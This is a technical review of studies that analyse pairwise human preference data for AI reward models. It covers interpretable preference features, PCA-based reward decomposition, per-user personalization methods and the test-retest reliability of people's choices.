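In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and kept the 18,319 that were in English and had a single exchange and a clear winner. GPT-4o read each prompt, the two responses and the user's choice, then listed the most likely reasons for that choice. It grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

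Most choices received two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |
| Each of the other 14 | 1–4% |

The total of 21 categories depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 2% would have left 13, and 5% would have left only the seven in the table. The categories also overlap. Thoroughness tends to make a response longer and conciseness makes it shorter, so a single axis for length might account for much of both.

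The list also has gaps. The prompt asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, and none of the 21 categories is about refusing a request. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that Arena visitors clearly dislike responses in which a model admits its limits. They had GPT-4-Turbo score about 5,200 pairs on 29 properties chosen in advance, then fitted a weight for each property to the visitors' choices.

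A plausible reason may also have little effect on what people choose. GPT-4o cited accuracy as a reason for 29% of choices. In the model Li and colleagues fitted, a response with fewer severe errors than an otherwise equal rival wins 63% of the time. Having fewer minor errors makes almost no difference (49%). GPT-4-Turbo identified these errors, and the visitors may not have noticed them.

### What the 89% measures

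Vodrahalli and colleagues write in their abstract that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". Elsewhere in the paper, the figure measures coverage, meaning the share of reasons that fall into the 21 categories. These categories contain 2,752 of the 4,469 distinct reasons, or 62%, so the 89% probably counts a reason each time it occurs.

Coverage doesn't measure how much people differ. Suppose that in each of two groups, half of all choices are for clarity and half are for accuracy. In the first group, every person chooses for clarity half the time. In the second, half the people always choose for clarity and the rest always choose for accuracy. Clarity and accuracy cover 100% of the reasons in both groups, but only in the second do people have different preferences. Vodrahalli and colleagues pooled everyone's choices, so these two cases would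 look the same in their analysis.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to check the reasons for 20 pairs each. They told these raters that most people preferred one response in each pair, and asked them to tick any likely reasons from a list of five or "other reason(s)". Raters ticked the reason GPT-4o gave for that pair about 70% of the time, and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

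This check was lenient because the raters were guessing why somebody else had made a choice, and one of the options was written for that pair. Someone who sees a plausible reason on the list has little need to think of another. The result shows that GPT-4o's reasons make sense to people, but not that the list is complete or that these reasons caused the choices.

Turning such reasons into measurements can make them easier to test. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model explains choices between pairs of options, condenses the explanations into K named dimensions, and scores options on each. The method then produces a direction in embedding space for each dimension, so researchers can check whether that direction predicts new choices. The researchers choose K, so the number of dimensions is not a finding.

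### Features learned from the text

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features before asking a language model to name them. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then compresses this difference into 32 numbers and rebuilds it from them:

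e_A − e_B ≈ z_1·d_1 + … + z_32·d_32

Each d_j is a direction in embedding space, and z_j is how far the two responses differ along it. Training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt differences as close as possible to the real ones. The network is limited to about four nonzero values of z per pair, which encourages each direction to match one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. z_j is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when response B does.

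The autoencoder's 32 features describe how candidate responses differ, because it doesn't use people's choices. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven datasets. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five response pairs where the feature had a large value, and a smaller model tested the description on 300 other pairs. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test.

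The choices come in only at the last step, when a logistic regression estimates each feature's effect while holding the difference in length constant:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j·z_j + γ·length difference)

The table gives some of the effects, as changes in a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Direct, on-topic answer | +36 |
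| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

Many differences between responses have no detectable effect on the average choice. On Arena, Movva and colleagues found 22 features with reliable descriptions, but only seven predicted which response people preferred. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5–10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict about choices in each of six datasets.

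Movva and colleagues measure how well the features predict choices using a statistic called AUC. Given one pair that response A won and one that response B won, AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning in the pair A won. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a full reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

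Movva and colleagues tried sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features, and using more features did not raise the AUC. The larger sets had a higher proportion of redundant features, but they also had more distinct ones. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. Responses in this dataset therefore differ in at least 72 ways that a language model can name, although 32 features predict choices as well as 128 do.

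The features also match some of the reasons people give for their own choices. Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing. Across 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features on which the two responses differed, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive on the pair. This test is harder than the one with 50 raters, because the explanations come from the people who made the choices and the autoencoder had no access to them.

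Starting from the text can reveal features that a language model doesn't list when prompted for reasons. The strongest effect on Arena was people's dislike of refusals, which is missing from the list of 21 categories. Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model generates principles that might explain people's choices, on Arena data, and it didn't find this effect either. Across five datasets, 28 of that method's top 50 features predicted choices, compared with 43 of 50 from the autoencoder.

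A single feature can strongly affect what a reward model learns. A model trained on Arena data picked the best response in only 8.9% of safety tests, where random guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest refusal feature values and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

### Features that change sign

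People may like a feature in one dataset and dislike it in another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose features general enough to occur in several of them, and had a language model judge which of two responses showed a feature more. An informal tone made a response more likely to win on Arena but was the most disliked of these features in PRISM. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Arena and Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment participants preferred responses that didn't.

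The prompts and candidate responses also differ, so these reversals don't show that the groups hold opposite values. PRISM asked people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to seem out of place.

The weight on a feature may not measure a preference for what its name describes. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. One user asked how a beginner could build a website, and the rejected response opened with the site's environmental impact. A reward model trained on these pairs could also penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

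Developers often combine several datasets to train one model. Opposite weights on a feature can then cancel out, as the weights on length did for users A and B.

### Features that divide people

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much people differ on each feature. They assumed that people's weights on a feature follow a bell curve, and estimated its average and standard deviation. The last column of the table shows how many people have a weight with the opposite sign to the average, as calculated from that curve.

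| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text as prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
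| Doesn't discuss food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

People disagree most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. Most prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Concrete suggestions have a slightly larger effect on average, but nearly everyone likes them. On food, 39% of people go against the average preference, but this matters little because almost everyone's preference is very weak.

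The two features that divide people most both concern whether a response uses prose or structured text, so they may reflect a single preference. Movva and colleagues fitted each feature separately and did not report whether people who like paragraphs also like prose drafts. We therefore can't count the dimensions along which people differ by counting the divisive features.

Preferences about lists varied with age, education and gender, and preferences about spiritual reflections varied with education and politics. Support for traditional, cautious and authority-respecting choices varied by country, although even a small difference can be statistically significant in a dataset this large.

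Knowing how someone feels about lists helps only slightly in predicting their other choices. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate weight for lists to each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and kept the other weights the same for everyone. This raised AUC on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, the gain was larger if the responses in them differed clearly in format.

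### Directions of greatest variation

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses PCA to extract reward functions from pooled choices. For each pair of responses, the method subtracts the language model's internal representation φ of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, giving z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). PCA on these differences gives as many directions as φ has numbers, which is 2,048 for one of the paper's models and 4,096 for another. Each direction w can serve as a reward function, w·φ, and the paper calls a weighted sum of these functions a Decomposed Reward Model.

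Their argument for PCA starts from the usual Bradley–Terry objective, with a penalty λ on large weights:

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²

E stands for the average over all pairs. At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] = 2λw

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is approximately ½ + c(w·z), where c is a constant. Luo and colleagues also shift the differences so that their average is zero, which removes the ½ term and leaves:

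cΣw = 2λw, where Σ = E[zzᵀ]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Any w that solves this equation is an eigenvector of Σ, and PCA finds exactly these eigenvectors.

However, c is −¼, because 1 − σ falls as w·z rises. The equation then becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive, so the only solution is w = 0. The problem comes from shifting the average to zero. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses, μ, contains the information about what people tend to prefer. If we keep μ, the same approximation gives:

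w = (½Σ + 4λI)⁻¹μ

Here I is the identity matrix. This direction depends on both μ and Σ, and is not generally a principal component. Luo and colleagues describe the connection with PCA as approximate and point out that PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction.

If everyone had made the opposite choice, PCA would still find the same directions, because every z would become −z and zzᵀ would stay the same. PCA finds how responses vary, which need not be what people care about. Suppose responses differ in length with a variance of 100 and in politeness with a variance of 1, and everyone always picks the politer response. The first principal component is length, although length has no effect on anyone's choice.

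The method nevertheless worked well in tests. Luo and colleagues applied PCA to 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and others by GPT models, and tested the first 100 directions on two benchmarks. The first direction had the best overall accuracy, and most of the other strong ones were among the first 40. On one benchmark, the first direction scored 73.5%, about the same as the 73.3% scored by a reward model trained in the usual way.

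The first direction may have done so well because φ came from models already trained as reward models. Such training makes the internal representation vary with the qualities that affect the score, so its direction of greatest variation is likely to be related to preference.

Luo and colleagues then combined 100 directions, using five labelled examples for each of five attributes, including humour and scientific rigour. The table compares the average accuracy with that of random directions. For each model, the random result is the better of two random versions.

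| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reward | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Random directions gave 72% of the improvement over a single reward with Gemma and 36% with Llama. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many directions to combine and a few examples to fit them to. PCA mattered more when φ came from an ordinary chatbot model not trained as a reward model, where the principal components scored 79.6% and random directions scored 63.0%. All these tests measure adaptation to a named attribute, not to an individual person.

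Principal components are also hard to interpret. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with PCA, only 4.9 of 32 components received reliable descriptions, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features.

### The signal that a few features miss

Compressing the embeddings into 32 features accounts for about 0.03 of the AUC gap between the features and the full reward model. The features achieve 84% of the improvement over guessing that a simple linear model gets from the full embeddings, so the linear model's AUC is about 0.5 + 0.172 / 0.84 = 0.705. The other 0.06 of the gap comes from information that the reward model uses but the linear model can't extract from the embeddings.

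Factual accuracy may be part of this missing information, because embeddings probably don't record whether a claim is true. Partly for this reason, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Their results therefore apply to more subjective requests, and a few features of style and content might explain choices much less well on the prompts they left out.

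A few simple features can explain most of what is predictable about choices in some datasets but much less in others. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement on Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

A sparse set of features might still capture the missing information if researchers start from a better representation of the text. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model's internal representations instead of to separate embeddings. The resulting reward model outperformed most mainstream ones on three tasks, with less than 1% of the trainable parameters.

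Some of what a reward model learns may also be undesirable. Shunchang Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, used sparse autoencoders to reduce reward models' incorrect preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination, without retraining the models. A short list of features that leaves out such errors could predict slightly fewer choices and still better describe what people want.

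The full reward model has no information about who made a choice, except for clues in the prompt, so its advantage over the 32 features must come mostly from things that affect the average choice rather than from disagreement between people. Predicting the average choice could therefore take many more features than researchers have named so far, even if people differ along only a few axes. Disagreement, along with people's own inconsistency, accounts for some of the choices that neither model predicts.

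## Along how many axes do people differ from one another?

Answering this question requires data on each person's choices, because in pooled data two people with opposite tastes look the same as two people with no preference. Researchers model each person's reward as a weighted combination of shared base functions, then check whether that person's own weights predict their choices better than the average weights do. In experiments with simulated users, researchers have found several axes of disagreement. In the most direct test on real users, published in November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable gain from individual weights.

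### Learning the base functions

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, short for Personalization via Reward Factorization. It has to find the base functions and every user's weights at the same time, which is difficult because the reward multiplies one by the other. Training that starts from random values can settle on a poor solution. PReF therefore works in three steps:

1. It applies singular value decomposition to the table of users' choices, which gives rough weights for each user and K rough scores for each pair.
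2. It trains a neural network to produce these scores from the text, so that the network can also score responses nobody has judged.
3. It adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

Without the penalty, nothing would stop the weights from growing, because doubling every weight and halving every base function leaves all predictions unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the penalty or the first step, their results varied much more across ten training runs.

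### Fitting a new person with a few questions

Once the base functions are fixed, a new user adds only K unknown weights. Finding them is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. PReF also chooses which pairs to show the user. It looks for the pair about which the weights that are still plausible disagree most:

uncertainty = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = Σ p(1 − p)·ddᵀ + βI

Here d lists the differences between two responses on the K base functions, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum in H runs over the questions the user has already answered.

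Suppose the base functions are length and formality, and β is 1. A user has answered five questions in which the responses differed by 2 in length and not at all in formality, and each choice was close to 50–50. The information about length is 5 × 0.25 × 4 = 5, so H is 6 for length and 1 for formality. A new pair that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of 1/√6 = 0.41, while one that differs by 1 in formality has an uncertainty of 1. The next question in PReF is therefore about formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

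Other methods skip the regression and train a network to infer a person's weights directly from a list of choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't do this correctly for everyone, even with unlimited choices, because it averages the choices and then applies a fixed linear rule. Suppose two responses always differ by 1 in some quality, and each choice is scored +1 if the person picks the response with more of that quality and −1 otherwise. A person with a weight of 1 averages 0.46, and a person with a weight of 3 averages 0.91. A linear rule that gets the first person right gives the second a weight of about 2 instead of 3.

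Adding response times solves the problem because they carry information about how strong a preference is. The failure comes from the linear rule, although Sun and colleagues present it as a limit of binary choices. Logistic regression can recover both weights without response times if there are enough choices.

### Simulated users and 28 volunteers

The finding that accuracy flattens beyond six base functions comes from PRISM prompts, but with preferences predicted by GPT-4o. The PRISM participants had mostly judged different responses from one another, so Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's survey profile, including their age, religion, stated values and desired chatbot behaviour, and asked which response that person would prefer. GPT-4o made about 110,000 of these judgments, 50 for each of 2,262 response pairs, which covered about 3% of the possible combinations of participant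 and pair.

The responses in each pair also differed by design, because one came from PRISM and the other was a language model's rewrite of it to suit a randomly chosen participant. So the count of six applies to people as GPT-4o simulates them from their profiles, on prompts that Shenfeld and colleagues chose because they were controversial. GPT-4o may rely on stereotypes, which would make people seem to differ along fewer axes and more consistently than they do.

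In a second dataset, the ways users differed were known in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes, such as length, humour and politeness, and gave each simulated user a preference on two of them. Each preference could go in either direction, which makes 84 different users. PReF used eight base functions here, and GPT-4's labels for the strongest axes resembled several of the original attributes. This shows that the method can recover clear, consistent differences when they exist.

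Shenfeld and colleagues then used the base functions from these simulated users to personalize responses for 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a rewritten version selected to suit the volunteer. The personalized version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

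PReF's win over GPT-4o is good evidence that the procedure produced responses these volunteers liked, but weaker evidence that the volunteers differed from one another. If they all preferred more engaging answers, for example, PReF could have learned the same weights for everyone and still beaten GPT-4o. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have each volunteer compare a response selected for them with one selected for somebody else. If volunteers preferred the responses selected for them, that preference would have to come from individual differences.

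### Signed weights, mixtures and ideal points

The number of base functions a model needs depends on how it combines them. PReF, like Eldagla and colleagues' method, allows negative weights. *LoRe* requires weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the base functions. With two functions, everyone falls on a line between two extremes, and with K functions, people can differ along at most K − 1 axes. Nobody's modeled preference between two responses can be stronger than the strongest preference among the base functions.

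Simulations by Eldagla and colleagues show the effect of this rule. With one base function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices and their method predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%. The simulated people were the same in both cases, so a published value of K means little unless we also know the rule for the weights.

In the main version of *PAL* (Daiwei Chen and colleagues, 2025), each person has an ideal point in a space of responses, and a response's reward falls with its squared distance from that point. A weighted sum, by contrast, treats each quality as something a person always wants more of or always wants less of. PAL builds each person's ideal point from a few shared prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

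Suppose a person's ideal answer is 300 words long. Measured in hundreds of words, the rewards for answers of length 1, 3 and 6 are −4, 0 and −9. No single weight on length can produce this order, because it would put either the shortest or the longest answer first. If y is the length of the response and a is the ideal length, the reward expands to:

−(y − a)² = 2a·y − y² − a²

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it doesn't affect the choice. The other two terms form a weighted sum of y and y², in which the weight on y differs from person to person and the weight on y² is always −1. A method based on weighted sums would therefore need two base functions to describe people who differ along only one axis.

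A second version of PAL lets each person's preferences vary with the prompt, which would suit someone who wants a short answer about a train but a long one about a diagnosis. *LoRe* points out that this version is a special case of its own weighted sum.

PAL's reported advantage depends on what it is compared with. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues report that PAL was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for users in the training data and 36% more accurate for new users. Other researchers later used the same dataset to compare PAL with a single reward shared by all users, and usually found a gain of less than one percentage point.

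### A formatting fault in LoRe

LoRe reported the largest gain from personalization on PRISM, with 71.0% accuracy compared with 62.5% for a shared reward. It had fewer than four training examples per person on average, and it did as well for new users as for users in the training data.

As described earlier, LoRe's public code put brackets around rejected responses only. Correcting this cut held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, which is no better than the general-purpose reward model that LoRe starts from. Eldagla and colleagues also removed 151 conversation turns that had no rejected response, where the old code had put a pair of empty brackets in its place.

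The 98% comes from their rerun of the code, not LoRe's published results. The LoRe team told Eldagla and colleagues in private correspondence that the fault had also affected the published accuracies. It isn't clear how much of the 8.5-point gain the fault explains, because the shared reward in the same comparison could presumably have used the brackets too.

The code had a second error. LoRe is meant to keep its base functions close to the direction that the original reward model uses to score responses, but the code loaded the model without its final scoring layer and took a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this before comparing LoRe with their own method.

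### What individual weights add to the population direction

Eldagla and colleagues call their method Reward Basis Decomposition. It penalizes the shared part of people's weights, w̄, and each person's deviation, δ_u, separately:

penalty = λ_pop·‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ·(average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users)

V contains the base functions, so Vw̄ is the population direction and Vδ_u is how user u differs from it. The two penalties let researchers restrain the individual parts without weakening the shared one. After training, they can set every δ_u to zero and measure how much accuracy changes.

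Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on 200 Community Alignment users who had judged English responses, with a median of 225 preference pairs per person. The reward model Skywork turned each response into 4,096 numbers, and the base functions were linear combinations of them. Skywork's own score predicted 64% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. All of this improvement came from the population direction, since removing the individual terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points.

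Three further checks gave the same result:

- **The penalty:** Removing the penalty on individual deviations did not help, so the penalty was not hiding them.
- **The amount of data:** The 37 users with at least 250 pairs gained nothing from individual weights either.
- **Other people's weights:** In both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a direction fitted to another random user.

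Eldagla and colleagues also tried to adapt the model to 60 people outside its training data. They kept the base functions and the population direction fixed and learned only each new person's deviation.

| Choices used per new person | Population direction alone | With individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With few choices, individual weights mostly fit noise and make predictions slightly worse. Even 50 choices per person did not produce a gain.

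The population direction, by contrast, predicts choices well even for people whose data wasn't used to fit it. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, almost the same as the second half's own direction (67.2%). The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but the scores they gave responses correlated at 0.92. In a 4,096-dimensional space, many different directions can rank the same responses in nearly the same order, so comparing scores is a better way to see what people share than comparing directions.

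A population direction may still be specific to one dataset. The direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, fewer than Skywork's original score did. This could reflect differences in the people, prompts or candidate responses between the two datasets.

### Could the test have missed real differences?

A method that can't detect individual differences would find none even if they existed, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with known differences. They created 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten named concepts and disliked others. In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, while a separate direction for each user predicted 91%.

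They also added artificial disagreement to the PRISM data by splitting users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction. They gave each user 15 pairs, about as few as in the real data. Individual directions predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared direction, so PRISM contains enough choices per person to reveal a strong disagreement.

But the artificial disagreement was very strong. Even at the weakest level tested, the two responses in a pair differed along the chosen direction by half the typical total distance between responses. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one of them would be 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the total. Real differences are uneven, and the qualities people care about probably account for more than 1/64, but these tests don't show that the method would find a disagreement about something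 subtler.

Real disagreement between people can also have little effect on how accurately a model predicts their choices. Suppose that, across many pairs of responses, the shared and individual parts of the score difference are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. A model with everyone's exact weights would predict about 68% of choices, and one with only the shared part would predict about 67%. The individual part changes the predicted choice only when the shared part is close to zero, and those choices are close to 50/50 anyway. If the individual part had a standard deviation of 0.5, including it exactly would raise accuracy by a little over two percentage points.

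In practice, researchers have to estimate these weights from noisy choices, and the estimation error offsets some or all of the gain. Eldagla and colleagues' results are therefore hard to reconcile with large differences between people that a linear reward can capture, but they are compatible with modest ones. Movva and colleagues' finding that people disagree about lists and paragraphs is consistent with this. They estimated one weight per person for a feature they had already identified, which takes much less data than estimating eight weights on unnamed functions.

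The simulated users also show that accuracy is a poor way to count axes, because a few axes can predict most choices without describing individuals correctly. Their preferences involved ten concepts, but a single signed function predicted 89% of choices, and accuracy stopped improving at four functions. The method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction.

The real-data results are also limited to one embedding model, Skywork, and to rewards that are linear in its 4,096 numbers. The method can't use a quality that those numbers don't record linearly, so it could miss preferences for a moderate amount of something. Each user's weights are also the same for every prompt. PRISM has few pairs per person, so a null result there is less informative than one in Community Alignment.

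### How many concepts can the embedding tell apart?

A model can't distinguish people along more axes than its representation of the text contains. To build distinct simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues first had to find named concepts that the embedding could separate. If "safety" and "values" point in the same direction in the embedding, the model can't tell a user who likes safe responses from one who likes responses with good values.

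The embedding separated far fewer qualities than the 11 initial concepts named. Together, those concepts had an effective rank of 3.48. Five of them describe general quality and had an effective rank of only 1.54, so they behaved more like one or two dimensions than five.

The researchers then dropped most of the quality concepts and added six about style, which gave them 12 concepts with an effective rank of 5.19. The list was only one concept longer than before, but the new concepts overlapped less. A different language model wrote the example texts for the second list, which may also have affected the result.

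The figures 3.5 and 5.2 describe how Skywork represents texts that a language model wrote to illustrate certain words, not the number of ways people differ. Training may have encouraged the overlap, because Skywork learned to give each response a single score, and that does little to separate different kinds of good response. Another embedding might separate safety from values and reveal disagreements that don't show up in this one.

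### Gains reported by other methods

Other researchers do report that personalization improves predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Gyuseok Lee and colleagues, April 2026) represents each person as a bell curve, instead of a single point, in a shared space. The curve is wide if the person has made few choices or inconsistent ones. Each base function has its own bell curve, and a person's weight on the function is larger if the two curves are close. As in LoRe, the weights are positive and add up to 1.

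The method also makes cautious predictions when the base functions disagree about a pair:

P(first preferred) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

μ is the weighted average of the score differences on the base functions, and s² is their weighted variance. If μ is 1 and all the functions agree, so that s² is 0, the probability is 73%. If μ is still 1 but s² is 4, the probability falls to 65%.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on PRISM and on the Reddit summaries, using 150 training examples per person for the summaries. The table shows average accuracy across users in the training data and new users.

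| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Variational reward factorization | 61.8% | 62.9% |

These results show no sign of LoRe's formatting fault. Lee and colleagues do not describe how they formatted the text, but if every rejected response had been in brackets, accuracy should have been far above 60%, and LoRe itself scored no better than the shared reward. They paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses in each PRISM interaction, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Eldagla and colleagues.

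The gain of 1.7 points on PRISM may not come from individual differences. The new method changes the training objective as well as adding personal weights, and without its cautious predictions it scored 58.2%, below the shared reward. Lee and colleagues found that its lead over PAL was largest when both methods had only one example per new user, which they attribute to the patterns it learns from other users. But one choice gives very little information about a person, so much of the lead probably comes from a better model of what people have in common. Replacing each person's weights with the average, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would show whether individual differences contribute to the gain.

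*Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a separate learning task. It trains starting weights that can adapt to a new person in a few steps, and gives extra emphasis to users whose preferences are hard to learn. The sample code formats preferred and rejected responses the same way, but it loads ready-made embeddings for the PRISM evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the responses were formatted differently in the training data.

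The largest recent gain comes from a model whose weights depend on the prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with several scoring functions ("experts") and a router that sets each expert's weight for each prompt. In the usual version, the router gave all five experts nearly equal weight, and the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.59. If every pair had that correlation, one component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.59) / 5 = 67% of the variance, so the five experts were far from five separate dimensions.

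Wang and colleagues then added penalties that encouraged the router to use few experts per prompt and the experts to disagree with one another. The average correlation fell to 0.01. Adapting the router with 50 examples now raised accuracy on RPR, a personalization benchmark, by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the usual version. The formatting fault is an unlikely explanation, because the models scored only 70–73% on the forum data that Wang and colleagues used to study the experts.

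On that forum data, the experts specialized in subjects such as cooking, fiction and academic questions. Adding experts can therefore improve a reward model simply because prompts differ, even if everyone would make the same choice on each prompt. The best K was six for PReF's simulated PRISM users and 12 for variational reward factorization on real PRISM data. These numbers don't count the axes along which people differ either, because the base functions in both methods have to predict the average choice as well as the differences between people.

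## How much of the disagreement between people is stable preference?

Eldagla and colleagues found that individual weights did not improve their predictions. Perhaps people want much the same things from an AI response, or perhaps their choices are too erratic for a model to learn what each person wants. To find out, researchers need to know how often people give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

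### Reliability

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. Researchers estimate it by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the two sets of answers.

Chance variation weakens the correlation between any two measurements, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

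The formula treats each answer as a stable part plus unrelated noise. Noise makes each measurement vary more without changing how much the two vary together, so it lowers their correlation. Suppose the true correlation between liking formal responses and liking detailed ones is 0.8, and researchers measure both with a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Formality and detail are nearly the same taste, but the correlation of 0.4 can make them look mostly separate. Noise can create false axes in this way. If four questions all have a true correlation of 0.8 with one another, the effective rank calculated from their eigenvalues is 1.8. If noise reduces the correlations to 0.4, the effective rank rises to 3.3.

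Noise can also hide a weak axis. With the same reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 is measured as 0.15. In a sample of 100 people, about one in seven pairs of unrelated questions has a correlation at least that strong by chance.

Choices between responses have the same problem. If 100 people each choose ten times at random between a long response and a short one, about 11 of them will pick the same length at least eight times. A model fitted to these choices would give those 11 people strong weights on length.

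### How often people repeat a choice

In most preference datasets, nobody judges the same responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one exception, in which ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days. In each pair, only one response drew on personal information about the user. People preferred the same response both times in 68% of comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". People may well change their minds more often when they see little difference between the responses, but with so few comparisons this gap could be chance.

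Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict people's choices. If people repeat 68% of their choices between two options, a perfect model of each person would correctly predict between 68% and 80% of them. It would predict 80% if every choice had an 80% chance of going a particular way, because two choices about the same pair would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It would predict 68% if people were certain about 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. In Community Alignment, the population direction predicted 67% of held-out choices. Those were different people and different pairs, but the comparison suggests that modeling individual tastes may improve predictions little.

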